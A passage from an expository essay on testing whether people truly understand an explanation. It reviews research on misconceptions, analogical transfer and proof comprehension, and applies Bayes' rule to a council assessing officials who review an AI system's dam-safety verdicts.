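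If people reason from a stable theory, a tester can identify it with one well-chosen case and predict their answers to many others. If they assemble answers from whatever a situation calls up, one new case is a small sample, because someone who passes it might fail the next one with the same structure.

The evidence from the Force Concept Inventory is mixed on whether students' wrong ideas are stable. Yasuda, Hull and Mae (2023) found in *Visualizing Depth of Student Conceptual Understanding Using Subquestions and Alluvial Diagrams* that many students who correctly applied the third law to the car and the truck thought it no longer held at the end of the push. The same students tended to answer similarly about two people pushing apart in office chairs, which suggests a stable idea. Yasuda and colleagues also mention an experiment in which Stewart, Griffin and Stewart changed the objects in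 some items, for example replacing the truck and the car with a bowling ball and a marble. The average score hardly changed, but individual students could have changed their answers in both directions without affecting the average, so this doesn't settle whether each student was consistent. The large gap between the roof and table questions about two falling balls fits diSessa's view better.

### When the old idea survives

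A student who gives the right answer for the right reason may still hold the old idea. The psychologists Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel tested for this by timing people as they judged sets of four short statements true or false. In one set, "rocks are composed of matter" is true according to both science and intuition, and "numbers are composed of matter" is false according to both. Science and intuition disagree on the other two. "Air is composed of matter" is true but seems false because air seems like empty space, while "fire is composed of matter" is false but seems true because fire looks like a thing. If learning science erases the old idea, people who know the science should judge all four about equally fast.

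*Ghosts of Theories Past* (Shtulman and Valcarcel, 2011), an early version of the study with 65 students, found that they judged 90% of the statements about matter correctly when science and intuition agreed, and 61% when they conflicted. Students also generally took longer on the conflicting statements, even counting only correct answers. Their most common confidence rating was "100% certain", although they got more than a quarter of the statements wrong.

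The full study followed in 2012, with 150 students and 200 statements from ten fields. Scientific American's *Your Scientific Reasoning Is More Flawed Than You Think* reports that students took almost half a second longer, on average, on conflicting statements. The students with the best overall accuracy were especially slow on these statements. That is hard to explain by the alternative the article raises, that students learn counterintuitive facts less well and so take longer to retrieve them.

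Some of the delay may come from debatable statements. The answer key marks "fire is composed of matter" as false, but a flame contains hot gas and soot, which are matter, so a careful chemist might hesitate. The effect appears across many concepts, though, so a few debatable statements are unlikely to explain all of it.

Shtulman and Harrington (2016), in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, repeated the task with 104 students and 48 older adults. Counting only correct answers, the students were 0.36 seconds slower on conflicting statements, and the older adults were 0.69 seconds slower. Ten of the older adults were science professors. They made fewer mistakes than the others but were still 0.46 seconds slower on conflicting statements. Ten professors are too few to show whether a career in science shortens the delay.

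Shtulman and Harrington take their results as support for the theory view, partly because the delay appeared for at least four of the five concepts in every field. This evidence is not very strong, because unconnected wrong beliefs could produce the same pattern. Shtulman and Harrington would need to show that the related beliefs cohere within one person.

Other teams have also found the delay. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues tested 25 people with doctorates in physics. They judged physics statements correctly 96% of the time when intuition agreed with science and 81% when it did not, and they took about 0.6 seconds longer on the conflicting ones. Feeney and Travers (2018), in *Are naïve and scientific theories accessed by reasoning processes sequentially*, tracked people's mouse movements as they answered 200 questions in ten fields. People were slower when science and intuition conflicted,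 but the intuitive idea did not affect their movements any earlier than the scientific one. So the two ideas seem to compete from the start, rather than the wrong one coming first and the right one correcting it. *Neural Mechanisms of Inhibition in Scientific Reasoning* reports a weaker result, in which participants were less accurate on conflicting statements but the delay was statistically significant for only one of the two types.

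Teaching can help people choose the scientific idea without stopping the intuitive one from competing with it. Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, gave 138 students a seven-minute tutorial on either living things or matter. The tutorial explained the science and addressed the usual misconception. The students then judged statements about things that had not come up in the first round. In the field they had just studied, the accuracy gap between intuitive and counterintuitive statements fell from 10 percentage points to 4. They also got faster, but no more than in the field without a tutorial, so the speed gain probably came from practice with the task.

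People can also fall back on the old idea when they have to hurry. Shtulman and Harrington describe experiments by Deborah Kelemen and colleagues in which college-educated adults accepted explanations such as "the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life" under time pressure, but tended to reject them when they had time to think. Even professional physicists accepted some such explanations when rushed. An untimed test can therefore show that someone can reach the right idea, but not that they will use it in a hurry. If an overseer will have to review forty verdicts in an afternoon, some test items should have a time limit too.

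## How far do people carry what they have learned to new cases?

Near and far transfer differ only in degree, and how much the test case differs from the lesson greatly affects how many people pass. Psychologists have disagreed since 1901 about how far learning transfers. Much of the modern evidence comes from a problem about a tumour.

### The general and the doctor

In a problem devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker, a doctor has a patient with a stomach tumour and can't operate. Strong rays would destroy the tumour, but also the healthy tissue they pass through. Weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they add up only where they meet. Duncker reported that only 2 out of 42 people thought of this, both after prompting.

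*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) tested whether people would solve a problem better after reading a story about a similar one. In the story, a general wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Many roads lead to it, but all of them have mines that only a large force would set off. The general splits the army into small groups and sends each down a different road, so that they all reach the fortress at the same time.

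| What the students had | Share who found the solution with several rays |
|---|---|
| No story | 8% of 50 |
| The story in front of them, and a hint that it might help | 76% of 47 |
| The story memorised along with two others, and a hint that one might help | 92% of 12 |
| The story memorised along with two others, no hint | 20% of 15 |
| The story memorised alone, no hint | 41% of 17 |
| The same 17 students, in total, after a hint | 76% |

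The students who memorised three stories remembered the one about the fortress about equally well with and without the hint. On average, they recalled about 32 of its 43 parts with the hint and 34 without it. So those without the hint remembered the general's solution, but 12 of the 15 said it had not occurred to them to use any of the stories. The groups were small, but Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that students did significantly better with a hint.

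To carry an idea over, a person has to notice that the old case is relevant and work out how it applies. People can fail at the second step even with a hint. Some students read a version of the story in which the general splits the army in the same way, but for a parade that the whole country can see. Of these, 49% solved the tumour problem, compared with 76% of those who read about the attack. People can also carry over the wrong idea. In an experiment with ten students per group, one group read that the general dug a tunnel under the mines. Eight of them suggested cutting or tunnelling through to the tumour, although the problem rules out operating. Five of the ten students who read no story suggested this too, so the tunnel story explains only part of the result.

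Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, studied what makes people notice an analogy. They replaced the story of the general with one about a physics laboratory that has to mend the filament inside a sealed light bulb. A laser strong enough to do it would shatter the glass, so the staff aim several weak lasers from different sides. They then changed the surface of the story by replacing the lasers with ultrasound, which is less like the doctor's rays. They also changed its structure in some versions, so that the glass was in no danger and the staff used several machines only because each was too weak.

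| Story | Solved the tumour problem before a hint | In total, after a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Lasers, glass would break | 69% | 75% |
| Ultrasound, glass would break | 38% | 81% |
| Lasers, machines too weak | 33% | 60% |
| Ultrasound, machines too weak | 13% | 47% |

Changing the lasers to ultrasound roughly halved the share of students who solved the problem without a hint, but barely changed the share who solved it once they had one. Changing the structure lowered both shares. A tester who makes an item look very different from the lesson will therefore fail many people who could have answered it if told that the lesson applied.

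### Comparing two examples

In a 1983 follow-up, Gick and Holyoak had some students read a second story, about a fire chief who puts out a blaze by having a circle of people throw their buckets of water at once. The students then wrote down how the two stories were alike. Both before and after the hint, they solved the tumour problem more often than students who had read one such story and an unrelated one. Comparing the stories presumably helped because a story about an army and one about a fire have little in common except the idea needed to solve the problem.

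Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, tested whether students benefited from reading a second story or from comparing the two. Among students who read both stories, 47% of those who compared them solved the tumour problem without a hint, against 16% of those who did not. After the hint, the totals rose to 68% and 74%, respectively. Comparing the stories therefore helped students notice that they were relevant, but did not improve their ability to use them. Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003), in *Learning and Transfer: A General Role for Analogical Encoding*, found that people learning to negotiate also benefited much more from comparing two cases than from studying them separately.

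The benefit of comparing the stories did not last long in Catrambone and Holyoak's experiments. When students spent half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire between the stories and the problem, about 10% solved it without a hint, whether or not they had compared the stories, which is no better than people who have read no story. After a week, 6% or 7% did. With a hint, between 38% and 71% still solved it, so most of the loss came from failing to notice that the stories were relevant. Catrambone and Holyoak did get unprompted solutions after a week by using three stories, asking detailed questions about them and rewording the tumour problem to stress what it shared with the stories. This result is less impressive because the rewording helped students notice the similarity.

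### What beginners see in a problem

Beginners may miss a connection because they sort problems by the wrong features. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course to group 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them, without using pencil and paper. Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average. The undergraduates grouped problems by the objects in them, such as rotating discs or blocks on slopes. The doctoral students grouped them by physical principle, such as conservation of energy or Newton's second law, so a problem about a spring could go in the same pile as one about a slope. The doctoral students also took longer, about 45 seconds a problem compared with 30.

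Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 problems in which the objects and the principles varied separately. Two were identical except for the final question, which changed the law needed to answer it. A student who had taken one mechanics course grouped the problems by their objects, and labelled two of them "conservation of energy" because they mentioned energy, though both needed conservation of momentum. A physics professor grouped all but one of the problems by the intended principle. An advanced undergraduate also grouped by principle, but separated force problems with springs from other force problems.

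The contrast is less sharp than many textbooks make it. Chi and colleagues' second experiment, as they report it, rests on one person at each level. Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer write in *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures* that attempts to repeat the original study often fail because the result depends heavily on which problems the researchers choose. Mason and Singh, in *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, gave the task to three classes of more than a hundred students each and found that the beginners who sorted best overlapped a good deal with graduate students. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, found that experts relied mostly on structure but still made more mistakes when surface features were misleading. Surface features can therefore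 mislead people who know the subject well, though they mislead beginners more.

### Nine ways for a case to be new

Another experiment by Holyoak and Koh makes "far" hard to define. They tested 21 students whose psychology textbook explained Duncker's tumour problem. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, the students tried to solve the light bulb problem in a laboratory, with no hint that it was related to their course. Of these students, 81% found the solution, compared with one of ten students whose textbooks did not cover the tumour problem. The success rate was only 20% among the students who had memorised the fortress story along with other stories, even though it was fresh in their minds.

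Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, proposed nine dimensions for describing how far a case is from what someone has learned. Three concern the content:

- the kind of thing learned, from a fixed procedure to a general principle
- the change the tester looks for, which may be in speed, accuracy or approach
- the demand on memory, which is low if the person only has to carry out a known step and high if they must also recall it and see that it fits

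The two experiments are alike on all three dimensions. Both involve a general principle, test whether the student takes a new approach, and require the student to recall the principle unaided. A hint would lower the demand on memory. The other six dimensions concern context, where the experiments differ.

| Context | Fortress to tumour | Tumour to light bulb |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | War to medicine | Medicine to repairing equipment |
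| Place | One laboratory session | Course to laboratory |
| Time | Less than half an hour | Three to seven days |
| Purpose | Memory exercise to problem-solving | Coursework to problem-solving |
| Company | Alone both times | Class discussion, then alone |
| Form | Written both times | Text, pictures and talk, then written |

The students with the textbook faced a bigger change in place, time, company and form, yet four times as large a share of them succeeded. Holyoak and Koh attribute this mainly to how alike the two problems are. A laser resembles an X-ray far more than an army does, and both problems have a target inside something fragile. The students had probably also learned the tumour problem better, from an illustrated explanation and a class, than people learn a story in a memory exercise. Either way, the rows of the table don't add up to a single distance.

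Barnett and Ceci argue that this is why a century of research had not settled whether far transfer happens. Researchers had been comparing "apples and oranges", and a single average for far transfer would make little sense. They see substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, but they say nobody has tested the conditions that matter for many of the most important questions.

### The case against far transfer

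Around 1900, many teachers believed that Latin and geometry trained the mind in general, much as exercise trains a muscle. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested this belief in 1901. For example, they had people practise judging the areas of rectangles and then judge other shapes and sizes, where the practice helped much less. Thorndike concluded that practice at one task helps with another only as far as the two have elements in common. The National Academies chapter on transfer credits this work with raising serious doubts about the idea of a "mental muscle", but criticises the theory of common elements because Thorndike never made clear what counts as an element. The National Academies point out that a researcher who sees transfer and then decides which elements must have been the same is arguing in a circle.

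Douglas Detterman argued combatively against transfer in his 1993 chapter "The Case for the Prosecution". He held that almost all reviewers agree that little transfer occurs, and that many of the famous successes depend on a hint. In his view, a student who reads the story about the general and is then told it might help is following an instruction. His advice to teachers, which Econlib's *The Return of the Voice of Cold, Hard Truth* quotes with approval, was "if you want people to learn something, teach it to them".

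Research on training the mind has since given the sceptics stronger evidence. Chess players and musicians tend to score well on intelligence tests, but this may be because clever people are more likely to take up chess and music. To test whether the lessons themselves help, researchers give them to some children and compare those children with others. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, show small to moderate benefits of chess lessons, music lessons and memory training for other mental skills and schoolwork. However, better experiments find smaller benefits, particularly when the comparison group also does something new and interesting. Once researchers allow for this and for the tendency of journals to publish positive results, the average benefit of such training for distant skills is about zero.

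### The case for it

In experiments published in 1986, Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett taught people the law of large numbers, the statistical principle that a large sample is a better guide than a small one. They then tested people on everyday problems. A short lesson made people reason statistically more often and better. When the lesson used worked examples from one kind of problem, people improved just as much on other kinds. Catrambone and Holyoak cite these experiments as evidence that teaching an abstract rule together with examples can produce a good deal of transfer without a hint.

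In one experiment outside the classroom, researchers telephoned students who were taking a statistics course and said they were doing a survey about sport. They asked, for instance, why some baseball players have an amazing batting average two weeks into the season but nobody keeps it up to the end. A few lucky games can produce such an average over two weeks, but luck evens out over a season. Students near the end of the course were more likely than those at the start to give this sort of statistical answer to some of the questions. The effect does weaken with time. In a later study, Fong and Nisbett tested people two weeks after a short lesson. These people did better in the field the lesson's examples had come from than in another field, but in both they did better than people who hadn't had the lesson.

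Practice tests help people remember what they have read. *Testing Enhances the Transfer of Learning* (Carpenter, 2012) reviews studies of whether the tests also help with new questions, and sorts the studies using Barnett and Ceci's dimensions. In an experiment by Andrew Butler, people read a text about bats and then either answered questions on it or read it again. Those who had answered a question about how a bat's wing differs from a bird's were later better than those who had reread the text at saying how a military aircraft modelled on a bat's wing would differ from an ordinary one.

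Pan and Rickard (2018), in *Transfer of Test-Enhanced Learning*, pooled 192 such comparisons from 122 experiments. The average advantage of practice tests over restudying was 0.40 standard deviations, enough for the average person who took practice tests to do better on the new questions than about 66% of those who only restudied. The benefit was relatively large for questions that required people to apply what they had learned or draw inferences from it. It was among the weakest for material that people had read but the practice tests had left out.

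### Different distances, and one pass mark

Much of this disagreement arises because the studies differ in how far the new case is from what people learned. A child who takes chess lessons and then a mathematics test has learned no mathematics from the chess, so any benefit must come from some general ability that the lessons improved. But people who learn the law of large numbers and are then asked about a baseball player have been taught the principle they need. The poor results for chess are therefore little evidence about whether someone who has just studied why a dam is safe can say what would change if the ground were sand. Other researchers think such tests are altogether the wrong way to look for transfer. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* (2005) summarizes their view as being that transfer is everywhere if we know where to look.

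The sceptics are still right that people often fail to use what they know unless someone points them to it. This matters for anyone who sets a pass mark. Averages like Pan and Rickard's compare two ways of studying, so they don't show how many people would pass. For the tumour experiments, Holyoak and Koh put typical pass rates at about 10% with no story, 30% with the story, and 75% with the story and a hint.

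Suppose 100 people read the story about the general and then take the tumour problem as a test of whether they grasped its idea. Without a hint, about 30 pass and 70 fail. About 45 of those 70 could have solved the problem if someone had told them that the story was relevant, which would have left only 25 failures, and it seems harsh to say that none of those 45 understood the idea. Some of the 30 passes are doubtful too, since about 10 people in 100 find the solution without any story. A stricter tester might reply that understanding an idea includes seeing where it applies, and the sorting experiments partly support this. But that standard would probably fail most people, including some who would do well on a closer case.

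Tests for schools and professions usually use new cases that are closer to what was taught. *Teaching and Assessing for Transfer* (National Research Council, 2012) describes SimScientists, a computer-based course in which pupils study the food web of an Australian grassland and then work on a mountain lake. The animals and plants are different, but the subject and the kind of task stay the same, and it is obvious to pupils that the grassland is relevant. The National Research Council adds that such tests measure what students can do, which may differ from what they are likely to do in a given situation. The council's question about sand has the same limitation. The official learns from the question that the four reasons matter, but nobody will point this out when a report arrives on another dam with a different kind of ground.

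## What can be concluded when someone passes or fails on a new case?

Suppose the council puts its question about sand to 100 planning officials who have all read the four reasons, and half of them understand why the dam is safe. Of the 50 who understand, 30 answer correctly. So do 10 of the 50 who don't, which is what blind guessing would produce on a question with five options. Of the 40 who pass, 30 understand, so a pass raises the chance that an official understands from 50% to 75%. Of the 60 who fail, 20 understand, so a fail lowers the chance to 33%.

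Doctors reason in the same way about a screening test that misses some patients and alarms some healthy people. The general formula is Bayes' rule:

P(understands, given a pass) = (b × t) / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of candidates who understand, t is the share of this group who pass, and f is the share of the other candidates who pass. In the example these are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2. Changing the false-pass rate f while keeping b and t fixed gives the following results.

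| False-pass rate | Chance of understanding after a pass | Chance of understanding after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 30% |
| 20% | 75% | 33% |
| 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% |

If people pass 60% of the time whether or not they understand, the test is useless. Yasuda and Taniguchi found false-pass rates of about 60% on some Force Concept Inventory items, though students who do understand probably pass those items more often than that.

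Reducing false passes makes a pass much more informative but a fail only slightly more so. To learn more from a fail, the tester needs a test that more of the people who understand will pass. If 90% of them passed and the false-pass rate stayed at 20%, the chance of understanding after a fail would drop from 33% to 11%.

What a pass shows also depends on how many of the people tested understand. If only 20 of the 100 officials understood, 12 of them would pass, but so would 16 of the other 80, and someone who passed would still probably not understand. This is a problem for a test in an unfamiliar field, where few people may understand.

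Testing someone on more cases can give stronger evidence of understanding. In the original example, each pass triples the odds that the person understands, so two passes raise even odds to 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%. This calculation assumes that the two results are independent among people who understand and among people who don't. If the same shortcut works on both cases, the second pass adds very little evidence.

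### Where false passes come from

Sometimes a case only looks new. The official may have read about a dam on sand the month before, or the AI system's report may have mentioned sand in passing. The tester should find out what the official has already seen, and choose a case where memory and understanding lead to different answers. *A Special Issue Introduction*, a 2026 review of cognitive psychology in education, describes an example with made-up words. People learn that "blasimark" is an animal and "spaksvot" is a plant, and then have to classify "blasimart". The rule is that animals end in k and plants in t, so "blasimart" is a plant, but those who said they had memorised the words tended to call it an animal because it looks like "blasimark".

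Luck is easier to deal with, because the tester can ask for a reason as well as an answer, or use several cases. But people can sometimes guess the answer from the question. Someone who hears "Would the verdict still hold if the ground were sand?" may suspect that the answer is no simply because the tester asked. So the tester should also include changes that don't affect the answer, such as changing the colour of the blocks in Wertheimer's toy bridge.

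Other people pass because they already knew the subject or are clever enough to work out an answer on the spot. To estimate how often this happens, the tester can run a baseline test, giving the same case to similar people who have not read the reasons and counting how many pass. Using different people is safer than testing the same person twice, because the first attempt may teach that person something or give the case away.

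Whether prior knowledge makes a pass false depends on what the tester wants to conclude. A retired dam engineer who passes without reading the reasons understands the verdict, and that should satisfy the council. But a researcher who wants to know whether the AI system's reasons helped people understand can't count that pass as evidence that they did.

### Where false fails come from

The experiments with the general and the tumour showed how many people fail only because they don't notice that what they know is relevant. The remedy is to give a hint after the first attempt. Suppose half the people tested understand, and the hint raises the pass rate from 60% to 90% among them and from 20% to 30% among the rest. The chance that someone who passes understands is still 75%, but the chance that someone who fails understands drops from one in three to one in eight. The hint therefore makes a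 fail far more informative and leaves a pass as informative as before. If it gave away more of the answer, more people who don't understand would pass, and a pass would be weaker evidence of understanding.

People can also lack a fact that the lesson never covered. An official may understand that water seeping under a dam can carry soil away, but not know that water moves through sand much more easily than through clay. The tester can state that fact in the question, unless it is what the test is meant to check.

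The wording of a question can also affect who passes. If the council asks about "internal erosion in a cohesionless foundation", it will mostly test vocabulary. It could use everyday words and then try the question on a few dam engineers. If they get it wrong, the question is probably flawed. The engineers' pass rate also gives a rough estimate of t in the formula, just as the baseline group's pass rate gives one of f. The estimate of t will probably be too high, since an engineer knows far more than an official who has just understood one verdict.

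### Clowns on buses

When comparing how much understanding two lessons give, a control group serves as the baseline. In *Practicing Versus Inventing With Contrasting Cases*, Schwartz, Chase and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 128 eighth-grade pupils, within each class, to one of two kinds of lesson. Both groups got a worksheet about three companies that send clowns to events by bus. Each company had two buses of different sizes, packed equally tightly. One group first learned the formula for density, saw a worked example and applied it to the buses. The other group had to invent a "crowdedness index" that worked for every company. Three more lessons on density and speed followed the same pattern, and the inventing group heard the standard explanation only at the end.

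On ordinary word problems the groups did about equally well: the pupils who were told first scored 75% and those who invented scored 70%. The new case appeared in a biology test three weeks after the lessons. It showed trampolines with different numbers of people on them, sagging by different amounts, and asked how stiff each one was. The answer is a ratio, the number of people divided by the sag, just as density is mass divided by volume. The inventing group earned 53.5% of the marks for using a ratio, and the group told first earned 23%. Pupils who used ratios for most of the trampolines ranked their stiffness correctly 96% of the time. The others did so 1% of the time, and their mistakes usually came from looking only at the people or only at the sag.

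The day after the first lesson, the pupils had redrawn the clown worksheet from memory. Both groups remembered about the same number of surface details, but the inventing group reproduced 76% of the matching ratios and the group that was told first reproduced 52%. Some pupils who had been told first wrote down the density formula, although it wasn't on the sheet, and they got the ratios right about as often as classmates who didn't write it down.

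A second experiment with 120 pupils gave almost the same result on the trampolines, with 51% for the pupils who invented and 23% for those who were told first. Ability can't explain the gap, since pupils with below-average science grades who invented scored 41%, compared with 33% for pupils with above-average grades who were told first.

A more serious worry is that the trampoline problem resembled the inventing lessons, since both showed several cases and asked for a way to describe them. In *Why Direct Instruction Earns a C- in Transfer*, an earlier draft of the study, Schwartz concedes that the pupils might not have used ratios in an experiment of their own or at home. Schwartz and colleagues partly addressed the resemblance in the second experiment by giving half the pupils only one trampoline. The inventing group still did better, so it had learned more than a habit of comparing cases.

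The draft also includes a rare measurement of pass rates for people who had and had not picked up the structure. Among pupils who had redrawn most of the clown ratios correctly, 46% later solved the trampoline problem, compared with 23% of the rest. If half a class had picked up the structure, a pass would raise the chance that a given pupil had done so from 50% to 67%, and a fail would lower it only to 41%. This evidence is weaker than in the officials' example. But redrawing a worksheet is itself a rough measure of understanding, and the pupils had three more lessons in which to catch up.

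So the experiment is good evidence that inventing first helped these pupils on average, but the trampoline problem is poor evidence about any one of them.

### Learning the examples or learning the rule

The psychologist Mark McDaniel and colleagues have found that people differ in what they tend to learn from the same examples. In their test, an imaginary organism on Mars absorbs one element and releases another. On each trial, people see how much it absorbs, predict how much it releases, and then see the correct amount. The amounts follow a simple rule, an upside-down V, which people aren't told. After at least 200 trials, they make predictions for amounts well outside the range they practised on. "Exemplar learners", who have memorised the pairs, tend to give much the same answer for everything beyond that range, while "abstraction learners" continue the slope.

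*Learning Introductory Biology* used this task with university students. The teachers and a colleague sorted the exam questions in advance by how much they differed from what the class had covered. The scores below are adjusted for differences in general ability, as measured by college entrance tests.

| | Questions like those in class | Questions needing transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction learners | 83% | 82% |
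| Exemplar learners | 81% | 68% |

The sample was small, with 46 abstraction learners and 21 exemplar learners, because another 88 students never learned the Martian task well enough for the researchers to classify them. But a similar pattern had already appeared in chemistry courses. WashU's *STEM students who learn by example may miss key concepts, study finds* reports on a study of more than 800 students at a highly competitive university. About half had difficulty getting from the example to the concept, though their entrance scores were as high as the others'.

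Exemplar learners still got two thirds of the transfer questions right, so one answer is weak evidence of which kind of learner someone is. In a class with equal numbers of exemplar and abstraction learners, a right answer to an average transfer question would raise the chance that a student is an abstraction learner from 50% to only 55%, and a wrong answer would lower it to 36%. It takes many questions to tell two people apart, even when the two groups clearly differ.

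Asking people how they learn doesn't seem to replace testing them. McDaniel, Wally and colleagues (2025), in *Individual Differences in Student Learning*, gave students questionnaires on whether they study for understanding or mainly to memorise. The answers had no detectable link with the students' performance on the Martian task. The tendency to learn by rule or by exemplar does seem fairly stable. Herzog and Goldwater (2025), in *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, gave people five different learning tasks and found signs of a general strategy across them. But it is only a tendency, and an exemplar learner may still understand a particular idea perfectly well.

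### What a closed-book test can't find

Bransford and Schwartz have a different complaint about transfer tests. They compare the test taker to a member of a sequestered jury, cut off from outside information. The test taker can't consult books, ask colleagues, or try something and revise it when it fails. People do all of these things outside the test, and employers expect new graduates to be able to learn the job rather than already know it. Bransford and Schwartz therefore want tests to measure "preparation for future learning", meaning how well people's past learning prepares them to learn something new.

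In their study with Kay Burgess and Sean Brophy, fifth-graders and college students had to write a plan to save the bald eagles in their state. Nobody in either group had studied the subject, and all the plans were inadequate. The college students spelled better, but none of them mentioned that chicks may become attached to the humans who feed them. Then the researchers asked what the students would want to find out. The fifth-graders asked how big eagles are and what they eat. The college students asked what kind of ecosystem supports eagles, and whether today's threats are the same as the original ones. Judged by their plans, the college students had gained almost nothing from their extra years of school, but their questions suggest they would have known where to start looking.

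Burgess didn't have time to let the students learn about eagles, so their greater potential was only an inference, as *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* acknowledges. The paper also describes an experiment by Schwartz and Martin that did measure learning, by including material to learn from in the test.

They worked with 15 classes of ninth-graders on the statistical problem of comparing two scores from different scales, such as a high-jump record and a javelin record. The solution is to measure how far each score is above its own average in standard deviations, a measure of typical spread. A mark of 80 in a class with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 5 is two deviations above average. So it beats an 85 in a class with the same average and a standard deviation of 10, which is only one and a half above. Some pupils practised a graphical method their teacher had shown them.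 The others tried to invent a method, but none found one that worked in general.

All the pupils then took a test with a problem of this type near the end. Half the test papers also had a worked example of the method on an earlier page, with a similar problem to solve by following it. Among pupils who got the example, those who had tried to invent a method solved the later problem about twice as often as those who had practised one. Without the example, the inventors did no better than the others. Both groups followed the example correctly more than 85% of the time, so that page alone wouldn't have separated them. The inventors were better at recognising that the method applied to the later problem.

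After an ordinary test, the teacher would have concluded that the failed attempts at inventing were a waste of time. The teacher would have been right that these pupils couldn't yet solve the problem unaided, but wrong about what they had gained. Which of these matters to the council depends on how its officials work. If they can normally consult a handbook, a test with a handbook is closer to the job. But the worked example explained a method and left the pupils to apply it, whereas an AI system on an official's desk could answer the question outright.

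### Similar to whom?

All these tests assume that the tester knows which cases are alike. Joanne Lobato, who studies mathematics education, objects that learners may see other similarities. Suppose a class learns to measure how steep a staircase is by dividing the height of a step by its depth. The teacher then asks about a playground slide that is two metres high and stretches four metres along the ground, with a flat platform one metre long at the top. The right answer is 2 divided by 4, or 0.5. One pupil decides that the platform is the part that looks like a step, divides 2 by 1 and gets 2. The teacher marks this as a failure to transfer, though the pupil has carried over a lot, including the idea of dividing a height by a length.

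In the alternative, which Lobato calls "actor-oriented transfer", the researcher looks for any influence of earlier learning on what the person does, right or wrong. *Writing Knowledge Transfer* presents it as a new way to look at the apparent failures of mathematics students. *The Actor-Oriented Transfer Perspective and Its Contributions to Educational Research and Practice* (Lobato, 2012) treats the two approaches as tools for different purposes, which seems sensible. A teacher who learns about the platform knows what to explain next. A council also has to care whether the answer is right, because an official who carries over the wrong part of an explanation may approve an unsafe dam.

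How often learners and testers disagree about similarity probably depends on the subject. The Learning Scientists' *Learner Perceived Similarity and Transfer* describes an experiment in which people arranged pictures of animals on a screen, putting similar ones closer together. Their arrangements generally agreed with the researchers' categories, but that may be because most people already know what animals such as ladybirds look like. The physics beginners who sorted problems by springs and slopes did not agree with the professor at all, and an official new to dams is more like those beginners. The tester can check for this kind of disagreement by asking a few people new to the subject to sort the cases before the test and explain their groupings.

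### Matching the test to the conclusion

| Design | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New case, no help | After a pass, that the person can see where the idea applies and use it | After a fail, whether they lack the idea or didn't notice it was relevant |
| New case with a hint | Whether they can use the idea once someone points to it | Whether they would think of it unprompted |
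| Baseline group without the lesson | How many people pass without it | Which of those who had the lesson would have passed anyway |
| Random assignment to two lessons | Which lesson works better on average | Whether a particular person understands |
| Learning resource inside the test | Whether they can learn what is missing and use it | Whether they understood before the test |
| Interview about the answer | What they carried over, including wrong ideas | How they would do without an interviewer |

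A council with one official to test can't randomise, but it can ask about the sand with no help, then give a hint, and then hand over the handbook. Once it has given the hint, it can't find out whether the official would have managed without it. An official who needs the hint and then answers well may be fit to decide on this dam. Before letting the same person review the next ten reports alone, the council would want to see them pass some cases without a hint.

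## Can a test show whether a reader understands one particular argument?

A concept inventory covers a whole subject, such as force. The planning official needs to understand one report, not dams in general. The closest model in education is the proof comprehension test, which checks whether a mathematics student has understood one proof. Like the report, a proof gives a conclusion and the reasons for it, and a student can recite both without seeing how they connect.

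*An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics* (Mejía-Ramos, Fuller, Weber and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes seven aspects of understanding a proof and shows how to test each one. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is short enough to illustrate all seven. A prime is a whole number above 1 that can be divided evenly only by 1 and itself, such as 2, 3, 5 or 7.

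Suppose there were only finitely many primes, all on one list. Multiplying them together and adding 1 gives a new number. Dividing this number by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so none of them is a factor. But every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so the new number must have one that is missing from the list. This contradicts the assumption that the list was complete.

| Aspect | A question about Euclid's proof |
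|---|---|
| Meaning of terms | What is a prime? |
| Logical status of statements | Why does Euclid start by supposing something false? |
| Justification of claims | Why does no prime on the list divide the new number? |
| Main idea | How would you summarise the proof in a sentence? |
| Structure | Where does the proof use the fact that every number above 1 has a prime factor? |
| Transfer to another context | Could the same method prove something about a special kind of prime? |
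| Examples | What happens if the list is 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13? |

The first three aspects concern single lines, and the other four concern the proof as a whole. The question about examples reveals a common misreading, that the new number must itself be prime. For the list in the table, the new number is 30,031, which is not prime because it equals 59 times 509, but both of these factors are primes missing from the list.

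Only the transfer question goes beyond the proof itself, so *Practical Online Assessment of Mathematical Proof* (Bickerton and Sangwin, 2020) deliberately leaves transfer out of its checklist. But the transfer question is also the hardest to answer by searching the text for the right line.

### Two questions that look alike

For a recall item, the tester might ask which number Euclid constructs. Anyone who remembers "multiply them all and add 1" will get it right. A transfer item can build on the fact that every odd number is either one more than a multiple of 4 (5, 9, 13) or three more (3, 7, 11), written 4k+1 and 4k+3. The tester can ask whether Euclid's method shows that there are infinitely many primes of the form 4k+3, and whether it shows the same for 4k+1.

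Euclid's argument also works for primes of the form 4k+3, with some care. Suppose 3 and 7 were the only such primes. Copying Euclid's method gives 4 × 3 × 7 + 3 = 87 = 3 × 29, which doesn't help because 3 is already on the list and 29 has the form 4k+1. Leaving 3 out of the multiplication gives 4 × 7 + 3 = 31, a new prime of the right form.

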